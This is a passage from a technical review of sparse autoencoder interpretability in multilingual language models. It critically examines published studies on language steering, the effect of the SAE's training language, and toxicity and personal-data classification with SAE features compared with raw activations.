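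These results make it more plausible that separate models share features, but they don't show that separately trained SAEs would learn the same ones. A rotation preserves the angles between all directions, so every feature direction in the English model has a counterpart in the German one. Whether the German SAE learned a feature for that counterpart depends on its training. To test this, one could rotate the English activations into the German model's space, encode them with the German SAE, and check whether the same features activate as on the German translation.

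## Autoencoders trained on English text and on multilingual text

An SAE has a fixed number of features, and training assigns them to the patterns that reduce the loss most on the training text. If that text is mostly English, a Thai pattern competes for a feature with thousands of rare English ones. This applies to Gemma Scope, which many of the studies above used.

### Why rare patterns lose their features

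Under the L1 penalty, one can calculate what a feature is worth. Suppose a pattern of strength *s* occurs on a share *p* of the training tokens and overlaps with no other pattern. Without a feature for it, each occurrence adds *s*² to the squared error. With one, the best strength is *s* − α/2, and the error and penalty together come to α*s* − α²/4. Averaged over all tokens, the feature therefore saves

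$$p\,\big(s-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\big)^2 .$$

For patterns of equal strength, how much a feature reduces the autoencoder's training loss depends only on how often its pattern occurs in the training text. If Thai makes up 0.1 percent of that text, a pattern that occurs on one in a thousand Thai tokens occurs once in a million tokens overall. An English pattern that occurs once in 100,000 tokens is a hundred times rarer within its own language, but a feature for it reduces the loss about ten times as much.

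If a Thai pattern gets no feature of its own, one of three things can happen. An English feature may represent part of it. For example, if their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the English feature can cover 64 percent of the Thai pattern's squared length. The two patterns then share one label, which probably mentions only the English one. The Thai pattern may also be split among many features, as may have happened to Irish in Tiny Aya. If it overlaps too weakly with every feature to clear the thresholds, it stays in the reconstruction error.

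Merging would also make activations look weaker. In the example, a Thai pattern of strength 2 activates the English feature at only 1.6, a drop of 20 percent, even though the model represents both patterns equally strongly. This drop is similar to the gap of up to 26 percent that Sin and colleagues found between languages in Gemma 2 2B, so some of their gap could come from the SAEs.

The Llama SAE that Brinkmann and colleagues trained has a loss score of 0.93 on English but only 0.81 on Chinese. This gap seems to come from training the SAE mostly on English text, but Chinese may be harder for any SAE to reconstruct. Separating the two causes requires a second SAE, trained on the same amount of Chinese text. If it scored 0.92 on Chinese, the training language would explain nearly all of the gap, and if it scored 0.82, hardly any. Running both SAEs on English as well would show whether the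 Chinese-trained SAE does equally worse on English, which one shouldn't assume for an English-first model.

### Twenty-one languages against English alone

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) comes closest to a controlled test. For Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, it compares SAEs trained on English Wikipedia with SAEs trained on equal shares of Wikipedia text in 21 languages, including Maltese and Tibetan. Both kinds are JumpReLU SAEs trained on the residual stream with the same dictionary size, settings and number of training steps.

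The paper reports 2.1 billion tokens for each corpus, but 30,000 training steps of 4,096 tokens use only about 123 million. The multilingual SAEs were therefore trained on fewer than 6 million tokens per language. An English pattern that occurs once in 100,000 tokens would appear about 1,230 times in English-only training and about 60 times in multilingual training, so the multilingual dictionary probably captures less English detail.

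The test is steering. For each language, the researchers average the feature strengths over all tokens of that language and subtract the average for the other languages:

$$w=\bar z^{+}-\bar z^{-},\qquad z'=z+\alpha w$$

They add the result at one layer, with α fixed at 5 for Llama and 100 for Gemma, and keep the SAE's reconstruction error. The model has to translate an English sentence from FLORES-200. The instructions are in one language, such as German, while the edit pushes the output towards another, such as Arabic. The 20 languages besides English give 380 combinations.

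The share of outputs in the steered language comes from the fastText classifier. SpBLEU measures how many short sequences of word pieces a translation has in common with a reference translation, and COMET again scores translation quality. These are the results at five of the ten layers tested:

| Model and layer | Right language (%), English-only | Right language (%), multilingual | SpBLEU, English-only | SpBLEU, multilingual | COMET, English-only | COMET, multilingual |
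|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 14 | 52.2 | 54.4 | 24.9 | 24.8 | 73.2 | 73.6 |
| Gemma, 23 | 21.7 | 24.3 | 18.9 | 19.7 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Llama, 13 | 62.1 | 58.2 | 12.2 | 16.1 | 60.4 | 66.3 |
| Llama, 15 | 60.9 | 57.0 | 21.0 | 22.5 | 71.6 | 73.3 |
| Llama, 25 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 12.1 | 3.8 | 31.9 | 11.3 |

In *Multilingual Steering by Design*, multilingual SAEs usually do better than English-only ones on Gemma, but at the best layer the difference is so small that retraining from another random start might reverse it. On Llama, the multilingual SAEs give better translations at most layers, but the English-only SAEs produce the right language more often at layers 6, 13 and 15. These results don't fully support the paper's conclusion that multilingual SAEs consistently do better on both language and quality.

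The quality scores are also hard to reconcile with the language scores. At layer 19 of Llama, only 24 percent of the outputs with the multilingual SAE are in the right language, yet SpBLEU is 23.4. If the other outputs score close to zero, those in the right language would need to score over 90, but Llama without steering scores 31 in the language of the prompt. The quality scores may cover only some of the outputs, in which case a high SpBLEU could come from a minority of easy successes.

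The summarisation test uses 108 English articles with reference summaries in Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. On Gemma at layer 14, the multilingual SAE has a small lead over the English one, with 48 percent of summaries in the right language against 43 percent. On Llama at layer 13, it produces the right language more often (66 percent against 59) but scores lower on LaSE, which measures similarity of meaning. At layer 15 it scores higher on LaSE but produces the right language less often. Overlap with the reference summaries stays below 5 out of 100 for every SAE and for the models without steering. One printed Spanish "summary" mostly translates the opening of the article. These base models hardly summarise at all, so the task provides little evidence about which SAE is better.

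### Why the English-only dictionary does so well

The paper argues that features for other languages are weak or missing in an English-only SAE, which makes steering unreliable. That may be true of the features, but this kind of steering barely depends on them individually. The decoder is linear apart from a constant that cancels, so decoding the steering vector gives

$$W_{\text{dec}}\,w=\overline{\hat x}^{\,+}-\overline{\hat x}^{\,-},$$

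the difference between the average reconstructions in the two sets of text. Because the method restores the reconstruction error, the whole edit amounts to adding α times this difference to the original activation. If an English-only SAE splits the direction for Arabic among fifty unrelated features, the decoder simply adds the fifty pieces together again.

The experiment therefore tests how well each SAE preserves the average difference between languages. An English-only SAE could preserve that difference well without having any feature that a reader would recognise as Arabic. Comparing labels, firing patterns and reconstruction errors in each language would better test whether patterns merge or split. The steering results should also be compared with the plain baseline without an SAE, which beat SAE features in CLaS-Bench.

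### A rule for choosing the layer

*Multilingual Steering by Design* also proposes a way to pick the layer before any steering. At each layer, the researchers compute one vector per language, its average activation minus the average for the others, and the correlations between all pairs of these vectors. If λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix for *N* languages, the two scores are

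$$f=\frac{\lambda_1}{N},\qquad s=1-f .$$

The selection rule picks layers where multilinguality (*f*) and separability (*s*) are both about 0.5. These layers should have enough shared structure for fluent text and enough difference between languages to select one. The rule picks layers 14 and 23 in Gemma and a region around layers 13 to 15 in Llama.

The name "multilinguality" overstates what the score measures, which is how nearly the differences between languages lie along one line. Each vector measures a language's difference from the rest, so a weighted sum of the vectors is always zero and they can't all point the same way. If Spanish, Thai and Arabic have the same average activation and English has a very different one, the first three vectors point one way and the English vector points the opposite way. All correlations are then 1 or −1, so λ₁ is 4 and *f* is 1, the highest possible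 multilinguality, although English has nothing visibly in common with the other three.

This still gives a reason to avoid layers where *f* is close to 1, since the vectors for Spanish and Thai would then push in the same direction. It gives less reason to expect the best results at exactly 0.5, which the paper calls an operational choice. The result also depends on which languages are included. Eleven of the 21 are Germanic or Romance, and replacing Danish and Norwegian with Thai and Yoruba could change which layer is chosen.

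Gemma's layer 14 was clearly the best of the five tested, but at layer 23, which the rule also picks, fewer than a quarter of the translations and an eighth of the summaries were in the right language. Llama's layers 13 and 15 did well. The paper concludes that the right depth depends on the language model and not on the SAE. But at layer 6 of Gemma, both of the paper's own SAEs failed almost completely, while with Gemma Scope 74 percent of translations were in the right language, though their quality was low. This suggests that the right depth also depends on the SAE. The single value of α used at every layer may have been too high for some and too low for others.

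### Comparisons with published autoencoders

With Llama Scope, the same steering produced the right language in at most 2.4 percent of translations. The paper attributes this to English-heavy training text and the design of the SAEs. But COMET scores were below 10 at every layer, which suggests broken text. If the edit had had no effect, the model would have answered in the language of the prompt and kept a fairly good COMET score. The edit was therefore probably far too strong or on the wrong scale.

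In *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026) successfully steered Llama using SAEs from the same collection, Llama Scope, and of the same size (32,768 features). Steering with a single feature put 74 to 99 percent of translations into the intended language, so Llama Scope evidently does contain usable language features.

Few of the comparisons isolate the SAE's training language:

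| Comparison | Model | Layer | Dictionary size | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-only and multilingual SAEs in *Multilingual Steering by Design* | same | same | same | same |
| Those multilingual SAEs and Gemma Scope | same | same | probably the same | different |
| Those multilingual SAEs and Llama Scope | same | same | same | different |
| Gemma and Llama SAEs in the study by Zwirner and colleagues | different | different | 16,384 and 32,768 | different |

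The dictionary size for Gemma is uncertain. The paper gives it as 16,384 features, to match Gemma Scope, but also lists an expansion factor of 8, which would give 28,672. Only the first row's comparison can show an effect of training language, and even there the topics may differ, since Wikipedia covers different subjects in different languages.

### Switching the language with one feature

Adding a single feature tests it more strictly than adding thousands at once. Unlike ablation, it tests whether the feature is enough to produce the behaviour its label describes. Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this on Gemma 2 with Gemma Scope in *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*. They ran 1,000 English sentences and their translations through the model and found the three features at each layer whose average strength differed most between the two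 languages. They then increased or decreased one of these features by its average difference while the model continued an English prompt.

They used 500 open-ended prompts and scored the outputs with fastText and with LaBSE, an embedding model that compares meaning across languages. An output in the wrong language gets a similarity of zero. Dividing the average similarity by the success rate therefore gives the average for outputs in the right language, which the last two columns show:

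| Language | Right language, steering | Right language, prompting | Similarity, steering | Similarity, prompting | Similarity if right language, steering | Similarity if right language, prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 97.8% | 35.6% | 0.509 | 0.277 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Japanese | 93.8% | 59.8% | 0.435 | 0.444 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Spanish | 88.8% | 78.6% | 0.458 | 0.595 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
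| French | 85.2% | 62.6% | 0.395 | 0.477 | 0.46 | 0.76 |

Steering one feature is clearly enough to change the language most of the time. The comparison with prompting is less fair because the prompting results come from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B and the steering results come from the base version. Chou and colleagues also report the best of the three features at each layer, apparently chosen on the same 500 prompts.

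When the output is in the right language, prompting keeps it much closer to the English prompt than steering does, in all four languages. This may be because steering damages the content, or because the instruction-tuned model sometimes translated or repeated the prompt, which would produce a high similarity without a useful continuation. Chou and colleagues support their claim that steering preserves meaning by citing a similarity of 0.456 between two unsteered English outputs. That figure compares one output with another, whereas the steering figures compare an output with its prompt, so they don't measure the same thing.

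For Spanish and French, similarity was highest at layers 29 to 36, and early layers had little effect. In the multilingual study, the best layer of the same model was layer 14. The two experiments differ in the strength and form of the edit, and in whether the prompt asks for another language, so a layer that works for one method may not work for another. Chou and colleagues found that attention in layers 23 and 29 contributes heavily to the direction of the Chinese feature, and that in layers 30 to 33 most of this signal comes from layer 29. The later features may partly repeat a signal that the model already wrote, although this analysis is correlational.

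### What steering does to the answer

Model output can be classified as French even when the French is poor. In *Sparse Autoencoders as a Tool for Steering the Output Language* (March 2025), Zwirner, Hu and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B during translation and got the right language in 77 percent of cases for Spanish and 74 percent for French and Chinese. But BLEU, the usual score for overlap with a reference translation, was below 1 out of 100 for all three. One Spanish output repeated fragments of "policía" and "español" until it reached the length limit. A classifier readily labels such text as Spanish because every fragment is Spanish.

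Their 2026 study, from a student workshop at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, chose features by comparing six languages and set the steering strength from the difference in activation. The averages over German, Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese were much better:

| Model | Right language, prompting | Right language, neurons | Right language, SAE feature | BLEU, prompting | BLEU, neurons | BLEU, SAE feature |
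|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 98% | 5% | 96% | 30.9 | 0.9 | 9.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97% | 25% | 91% | 34.8 | 5.4 | 11.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 45% | 91% | 30.7 | 11.2 | 14.8 |

Steering with SAE features beats steering with language-specific neurons in every case, but its BLEU scores are less than half those of prompting. Zwirner and colleagues explain that the steered models mostly translated correctly but then failed to stop, continuing with another "English:" line or an endless "2.2.2.2". This extra text can lower the BLEU score of a perfect 40-token translation from 100 to about 30 if the model fills the rest of the 128-token limit with it.

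Several of the printed translations also contain mistakes, so run-on text can't be the whole explanation. The German one begins "Auf Montag" instead of "Am Montag" and follows English word order, and the Chinese one leaves out the verb for "crashed". Cutting each output after the translation and rescoring it would show how much of the loss comes from the translations themselves. Raising the steering strength by 50% increased language accuracy and barely changed BLEU, while halving it sharply reduced both.

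Zwirner and colleagues also tested Llama on MLQA, a set of questions about short passages. The passage and question were in English, the answer had to be in another language, and GPT-4 judged whether it was correct. There were 100 questions per language:

| Language | Method | Answers in the right language | Correct, of all answers | Correct, of answers in the right language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
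| German | steering | 38% | 27% | 71% |
| German | prompting | 36% | 27% | 75% |
| German | both | 84% | 60% | 71% |
| Spanish | steering | 80% | 44% | 55% |
| Spanish | prompting | 29% | 18% | 62% |
| Spanish | both | 95% | 64% | 67% |
| Chinese | steering | 82% | 46% | 58% |
| Chinese | prompting | 20% | 13% | 65% |
| Chinese | both | 96% | 55% | 57% |

Steering and prompting together work far better than either alone. Prompting alone probably did badly because this Llama is a base model and often did not follow the note asking for another language. The fourth column is almost exactly the product of the third and fifth, so a correct answer in English apparently counts as wrong. Most of the improvement in overall accuracy therefore comes from answering in the requested language more often.

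The last column is the better measure of harm, and Zwirner and colleagues interpret it as showing similar quality for all three methods. But a moderate loss is still possible, because only 20 prompted answers were in Chinese. Of these, 13 were correct, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 45 to 85 percent. Those 20 questions may also have been easier than the 82 that the steered model answered in Chinese. Having the unsteered model answer all 100 questions in English would give a proper baseline, since MLQA also includes English answers.

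## Classifying non-English text with the features

Unlike steering, which tests features by changing a model's output, classification tests how well they capture its input. Researchers run labelled texts, such as toxic and harmless comments, through the model, encode the activations with an SAE, and train a simple classifier to predict the label from the feature strengths. They train a second classifier on the raw activations and compare how well the two classify new texts.

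### What a good score shows

The classifier is usually logistic regression, which gives each feature a learned weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

$$p(\text{toxic})=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_i w_i F_i\Big)$$

Here $F_i$ is the strength of feature *i* over the whole text, $w_i$ is its weight, *b* is a constant, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. If the classifier scores well on new texts, this shows that the activations contain the information and that a weighted sum can extract it, but not that single features are interpretable. For example, logistic regression could still detect toxicity if the model's signal for it were spread over 500 obscure features.

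A classifier that uses SAE features can outperform one that uses raw activations simply because the features make the same information easier to use. The SAE computes its features from the activations, so they can't contain any information the activations lack. Suppose a direction for insults has a strength of 5 on one token of a comment and −0.5 on each of the ten others. The raw strengths add up to 0, the same total as for a comment with no insult and a strength of 0 on every token. An SAE feature with this direction replaces the negative values with zero before adding, so its total is 5. In this example, the SAE classifier does better because of the threshold, and a raw-activation classifier that used the highest value along the same direction would do equally well.

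### Toxic comments in five languages

In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) used SAE features to classify texts in several languages as toxic or harmless. Their results cover English, German, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, although their description of the data lists French instead of German. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, with Gemma Scope SAEs of 16,384 and 131,072 features at layers 9, 20 and 31.

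They pooled the features by summing each one's strength over all the tokens of a text, then binarised the totals by setting those above 1 to 1 and the rest to 0. For example, a feature with strengths of 0.4 and 0.9 on two tokens has a total of 1.3, so it counts as 1. Many Gemma Scope features have strengths far above 1 whenever they are active, so the binarised value probably records little more than whether the feature was active anywhere in the text. Keeping only the 20 or 50 strongest features on each token sometimes scored slightly higher but took more computation.

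The table gives F1 for the base model. The last column is the Jaccard similarity between the 20 most important features for English and for the other language:

| Test language | Trained on the same language | Trained on English | Overlap with English features |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.969 | – | – |
| Russian | 0.973 | 0.888 | 0.24 |
| Spanish | 0.926 | 0.768 | 0.21 |
| German | 0.945 | 0.710 | 0.10 |
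| Chinese | 0.856 | 0.592 | 0.06 |

Training on English instead of the target language lowers the score by 9 to 26 points. If toxic and harmless texts are equally common, guessing scores about 0.5, so the English-trained classifier recognises little of the toxicity in Chinese. The classifier also does better on languages that share more features with English, and the languages rank in the same order for both versions of the model. An overlap of 0.24 means that about eight of the 20 features match, and 0.06 means about two.

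The loss also occurs without SAE features. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) fine-tuned whole models on hate speech in fourteen languages and also found that training in the target language was the most reliable choice. In that study, the similarity between two languages best predicted how well a classifier transferred between them. Similarity can't explain why Gallifant and colleagues' classifier does far better on Russian than on German, which is much closer to English.

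When Gallifant and colleagues translated the texts into English first, the scores stayed within 0.003 of those for direct transfer in all eight comparisons. If the main obstacle were that English features don't respond to German, translation should have helped a great deal. The German texts may instead differ from the English ones in subject, or in what the people who labelled them considered toxic, so some of the 26 points may reflect a difference between datasets rather than languages. However, translation can also soften insults, so it may have removed the language mismatch while making toxicity harder to detect.

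### The comparison with raw activations

Gallifant and colleagues conclude that SAE features outperform the model's hidden states, its raw activations. Their own averages for the multilingual task show a near tie:

| Model and layer | SAE features | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|
| Base, 9 | 0.759 | 0.772 |
| Base, 20 | 0.794 | 0.792 |
| Base, 31 | 0.766 | 0.765 |
| Instruction-tuned, 9 | 0.754 | 0.755 |
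| Instruction-tuned, 20 | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Instruction-tuned, 31 | 0.751 | 0.755 |

SAE features reach the highest scores in the best settings, but the comparison favours them because the SAE classifier uses every token of the text, while the raw-activation classifier uses only the last one. The last token's activations may contain little information about an insult early in a long comment.

The results for small sets of features are more informative about the features themselves. Gallifant and colleagues also selected the ten features whose average strength differed most between toxic and harmless texts. At layer 31 of the base model, these ten scored 0.79, slightly more than the full dictionary, and sets of 20 or 50 scored the same to two decimal places. Detecting toxicity at that layer therefore doesn't seem to require combining thousands of features, though someone would still have to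 examine the ten to find out what they respond to.

### A classifier with no learned weights

The Qwen team used the same collection, in 13 languages, for a stricter test. *Qwen-Scope* computes the share of toxic texts in which each feature is active minus the share of harmless texts in which it is active. The few features with the largest difference serve as the classifier, and a text counts as toxic if any of them is active on any token. The team chose the features using 4,000 texts per language and tested them on another 1,000 per language.

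On English, this rule reached an F1 above 0.90 in both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, and using more than a few features added little. Because the rule has no weights, it can't reconstruct a signal spread across features, so its success is stronger evidence about individual features than the success of logistic regression. The chart of these results compares layers and numbers of features, but it doesn't compare SAE features with raw activations.

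Features chosen on English transferred well to many languages, especially in the larger model, but unevenly. The lists of toxic features overlapped most in the middle layers and between European languages. Tokenization could explain some of the unevenness. If a feature is active by accident on one token in a thousand, it will misclassify 5 percent of harmless 50-token texts as toxic. In a language that needs 150 tokens for the same text, it would misclassify 14 percent.

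Transfer scores also depend heavily on which harmless texts are used. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) trained classifiers on raw activations to recognise harmful English prompts and applied them to other languages. The usual harmless prompts came from an unrelated source. Replacing them with harmless prompts worded like harmful ones lowered the area under the ROC curve for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 0.003 in English, 0.042 in languages with moderate resources and 0.276 in languages with few resources. A toxicity feature that seems to work in Tatar or Amharic needs the same test, with harmless sentences that contain words used in insults.

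### Japanese community posts in two versions of Gemma

Features can also help explain why a classifier works. In *日本語追加学習は LLMの内部表現をロバストにするか*, a Japanese conference paper published without peer review, 深澤 (Fukasawa, 2026) compared the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B with a version trained further on Japanese. Fukasawa fine-tuned both models to assign each post to one of 107 online communities on the platform of Commune, Fukasawa's employer, using 280 posts per community. On 12,650 new posts, the Japanese version had an F1 of 84.2 percent, the original 83.5 percent, and a classifier based on word counts 67.6 percent.

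Fukasawa trained separate SAEs for each fine-tuned model, one per layer, with 9,216 features each. This avoids the poor fit that applying one model's SAE to the other could cause, and both sets explain about 89 percent of the variance. But as in the Arabic study, some of the differences between the lists of features may come from training the SAEs separately.

Fukasawa used Cohen's *d* to find features tied to a community. This is the difference between a feature's average strength on that community's posts and on other posts, divided by the standard deviation. The Japanese version had 1,490 strongly associated features and the original had 904, though the paper doesn't state the cut-off for a strong association. Of these, about 870 in the Japanese version (58.3 percent) and 490 in the original (53.8 percent) were specific to one community.

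Fukasawa then set the 20 features most strongly associated with a community to zero and measured how many of its posts the model still identified. Across seven communities, recall fell by an average of 58.1 points in the Japanese version and 74.2 in the original. Setting 20 random features to zero changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percent, but this is a weak control because random features are mostly inactive.

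Those averages compare layer 24 of the Japanese version with layer 22 of the original, because Fukasawa chose the layer with the largest effect size in each model. At layer 22, recall in the Japanese version falls by an average of 67.9 points, which shrinks the gap between the models from 16 points to 6. The remaining gap depends on a single community, about cars, where recall fell by 20.0 points in the Japanese version and 92.5 in the original. Without that community, the average fall is larger in the Japanese version (76 points) than in the original (71 points). The Japanese version may be more robust, but seven communities are too few to establish it.

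The test of spelling variants used 50 concepts that Japanese writers express in several ways, such as ミーティング, MTG and 会議 for "meeting". Fukasawa listed the 20 strongest features for each variant and calculated what share of them were not on another variant's list. The share was 57.9 percent in the Japanese version and 50.1 percent in the original, with similar gaps for longer lists.

Fukasawa interprets the higher figure as redundancy, since features for one spelling can make up for the loss of another's. But it also means the spellings share fewer features, 42 percent compared with 50. In Karne's Serbian experiments, high overlap between two spellings indicated a representation based on meaning. Separate features protect a classifier when someone deletes some of them, but they could hurt it when a post uses a spelling that was rare in training. Measuring accuracy on posts with the spellings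 swapped would show which effect is larger.

### Simple baselines on English text

The most thorough comparisons use English, and simple methods do better in them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 classification tasks and trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, first from these five and then with SAE classifiers added. They chose an SAE classifier for 14 tasks, and adding SAE classifiers slightly lowered average performance on the test data. SAE features also didn't help when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong.

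Their experiment with several tokens bears directly on the toxicity results. When the SAE classifier used only the last token, it beat the raw-activation baselines on 2.2 percent of tasks. Letting it take each feature's highest strength over the whole text raised this to 19.6 percent. Kantamneni and colleagues then gave the raw activations a comparable advantage, with a classifier that learns which tokens matter:

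$$\text{score}=\sum_t a_t\,(v\cdot x_t),\qquad a_t=\frac{e^{q\cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q\cdot x_s}}$$

The vector *q* sets the weight of each token, and *v* sets the direction to measure there. In the example with an insult of strength 5 among ten tokens at −0.5, using the insult direction for both vectors puts 96 percent of the weight on the insult and gives a score of about 4.8. When this baseline was included, the SAE classifier won on only 8.7 percent of tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that Gallifant and colleagues compared their method only with single-token baselines.

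Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, tested detection with single directions. They took 500 concepts per layer from the labels of Gemma Scope features, and GPT-4o mini wrote texts that contained each concept, along with hard negatives that used a related word in another sense. The table gives the average area under the ROC curve for two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models:

| Method | Area under the ROC curve |
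|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 |
| Linear classifier on raw activations | 0.940 |
| SAE feature that does best on the training texts | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| SAE feature whose label names the concept | 0.695 |

The gap between the two SAE rows is the most troubling result for anyone who looks up features by label. Usually some feature classifies the concept well, but it often isn't the one labeled with that concept. Word counts probably do well because a language model asked to include a concept tends to use the obvious words for it.

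Neither study provides much evidence about other languages, but Kantamneni and colleagues changed the language of three tasks between training and testing. On one task, detecting the phrase "living room" in a sentence, a feature labelled for mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 on English and 0.64 on French translations. GPT-4o translated the phrase into 15 languages, and the feature activated most strongly on the English phrase and not at all on the French one. Across eight tasks with various changes to the test texts, SAE classifiers often transferred worse than logistic regression on raw activations.

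### Personal data in Japanese and English

The best non-English evidence for SAE features comes from the companies that built the system. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a filter for personal data in messages to AI agents run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Goodfire trained classifiers to label each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these. The activations came from layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, and the SAE had 32,768 features learned from English and Japanese web text.

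The classifiers were trained only on synthetic messages to protect customers, then applied to real ones. SAE features beat raw activations on the combined Japanese and English data, and the advantage was much larger on real messages than on synthetic ones, possibly because the SAE had already learned its directions from ordinary web text, while a classifier on raw activations learned only from synthetic messages. SAE features also beat classifiers that learn which tokens matter, a type of baseline missing from the toxicity study.

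A separate comparison by language used only synthetic data. SAE features did better on Japanese but not on English, and the English result agrees with the English studies. The Japanese test used a different version of Llama and a larger dictionary, so the size of the advantage isn't comparable across languages. Goodfire suggests the SAE may help because Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support Japanese. It also lists the change from synthetic to real text, the smaller dictionary and the token-by-token task as possible causes.

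This partly answers the English benchmarks. It covers one task, outsiders can't repeat it on Rakuten's messages, and a fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, found as many items exactly and more items at least partly. The public toxicity texts would allow a fuller test. For each language, researchers could compare SAE features with raw activations pooled over all tokens, use an SAE trained on that language as well as Gemma Scope, and choose harmless texts that resemble the toxic ones. Even for language identification, where the features come close to fastText in Llama, there is no comparison with a classifier trained on raw activations.
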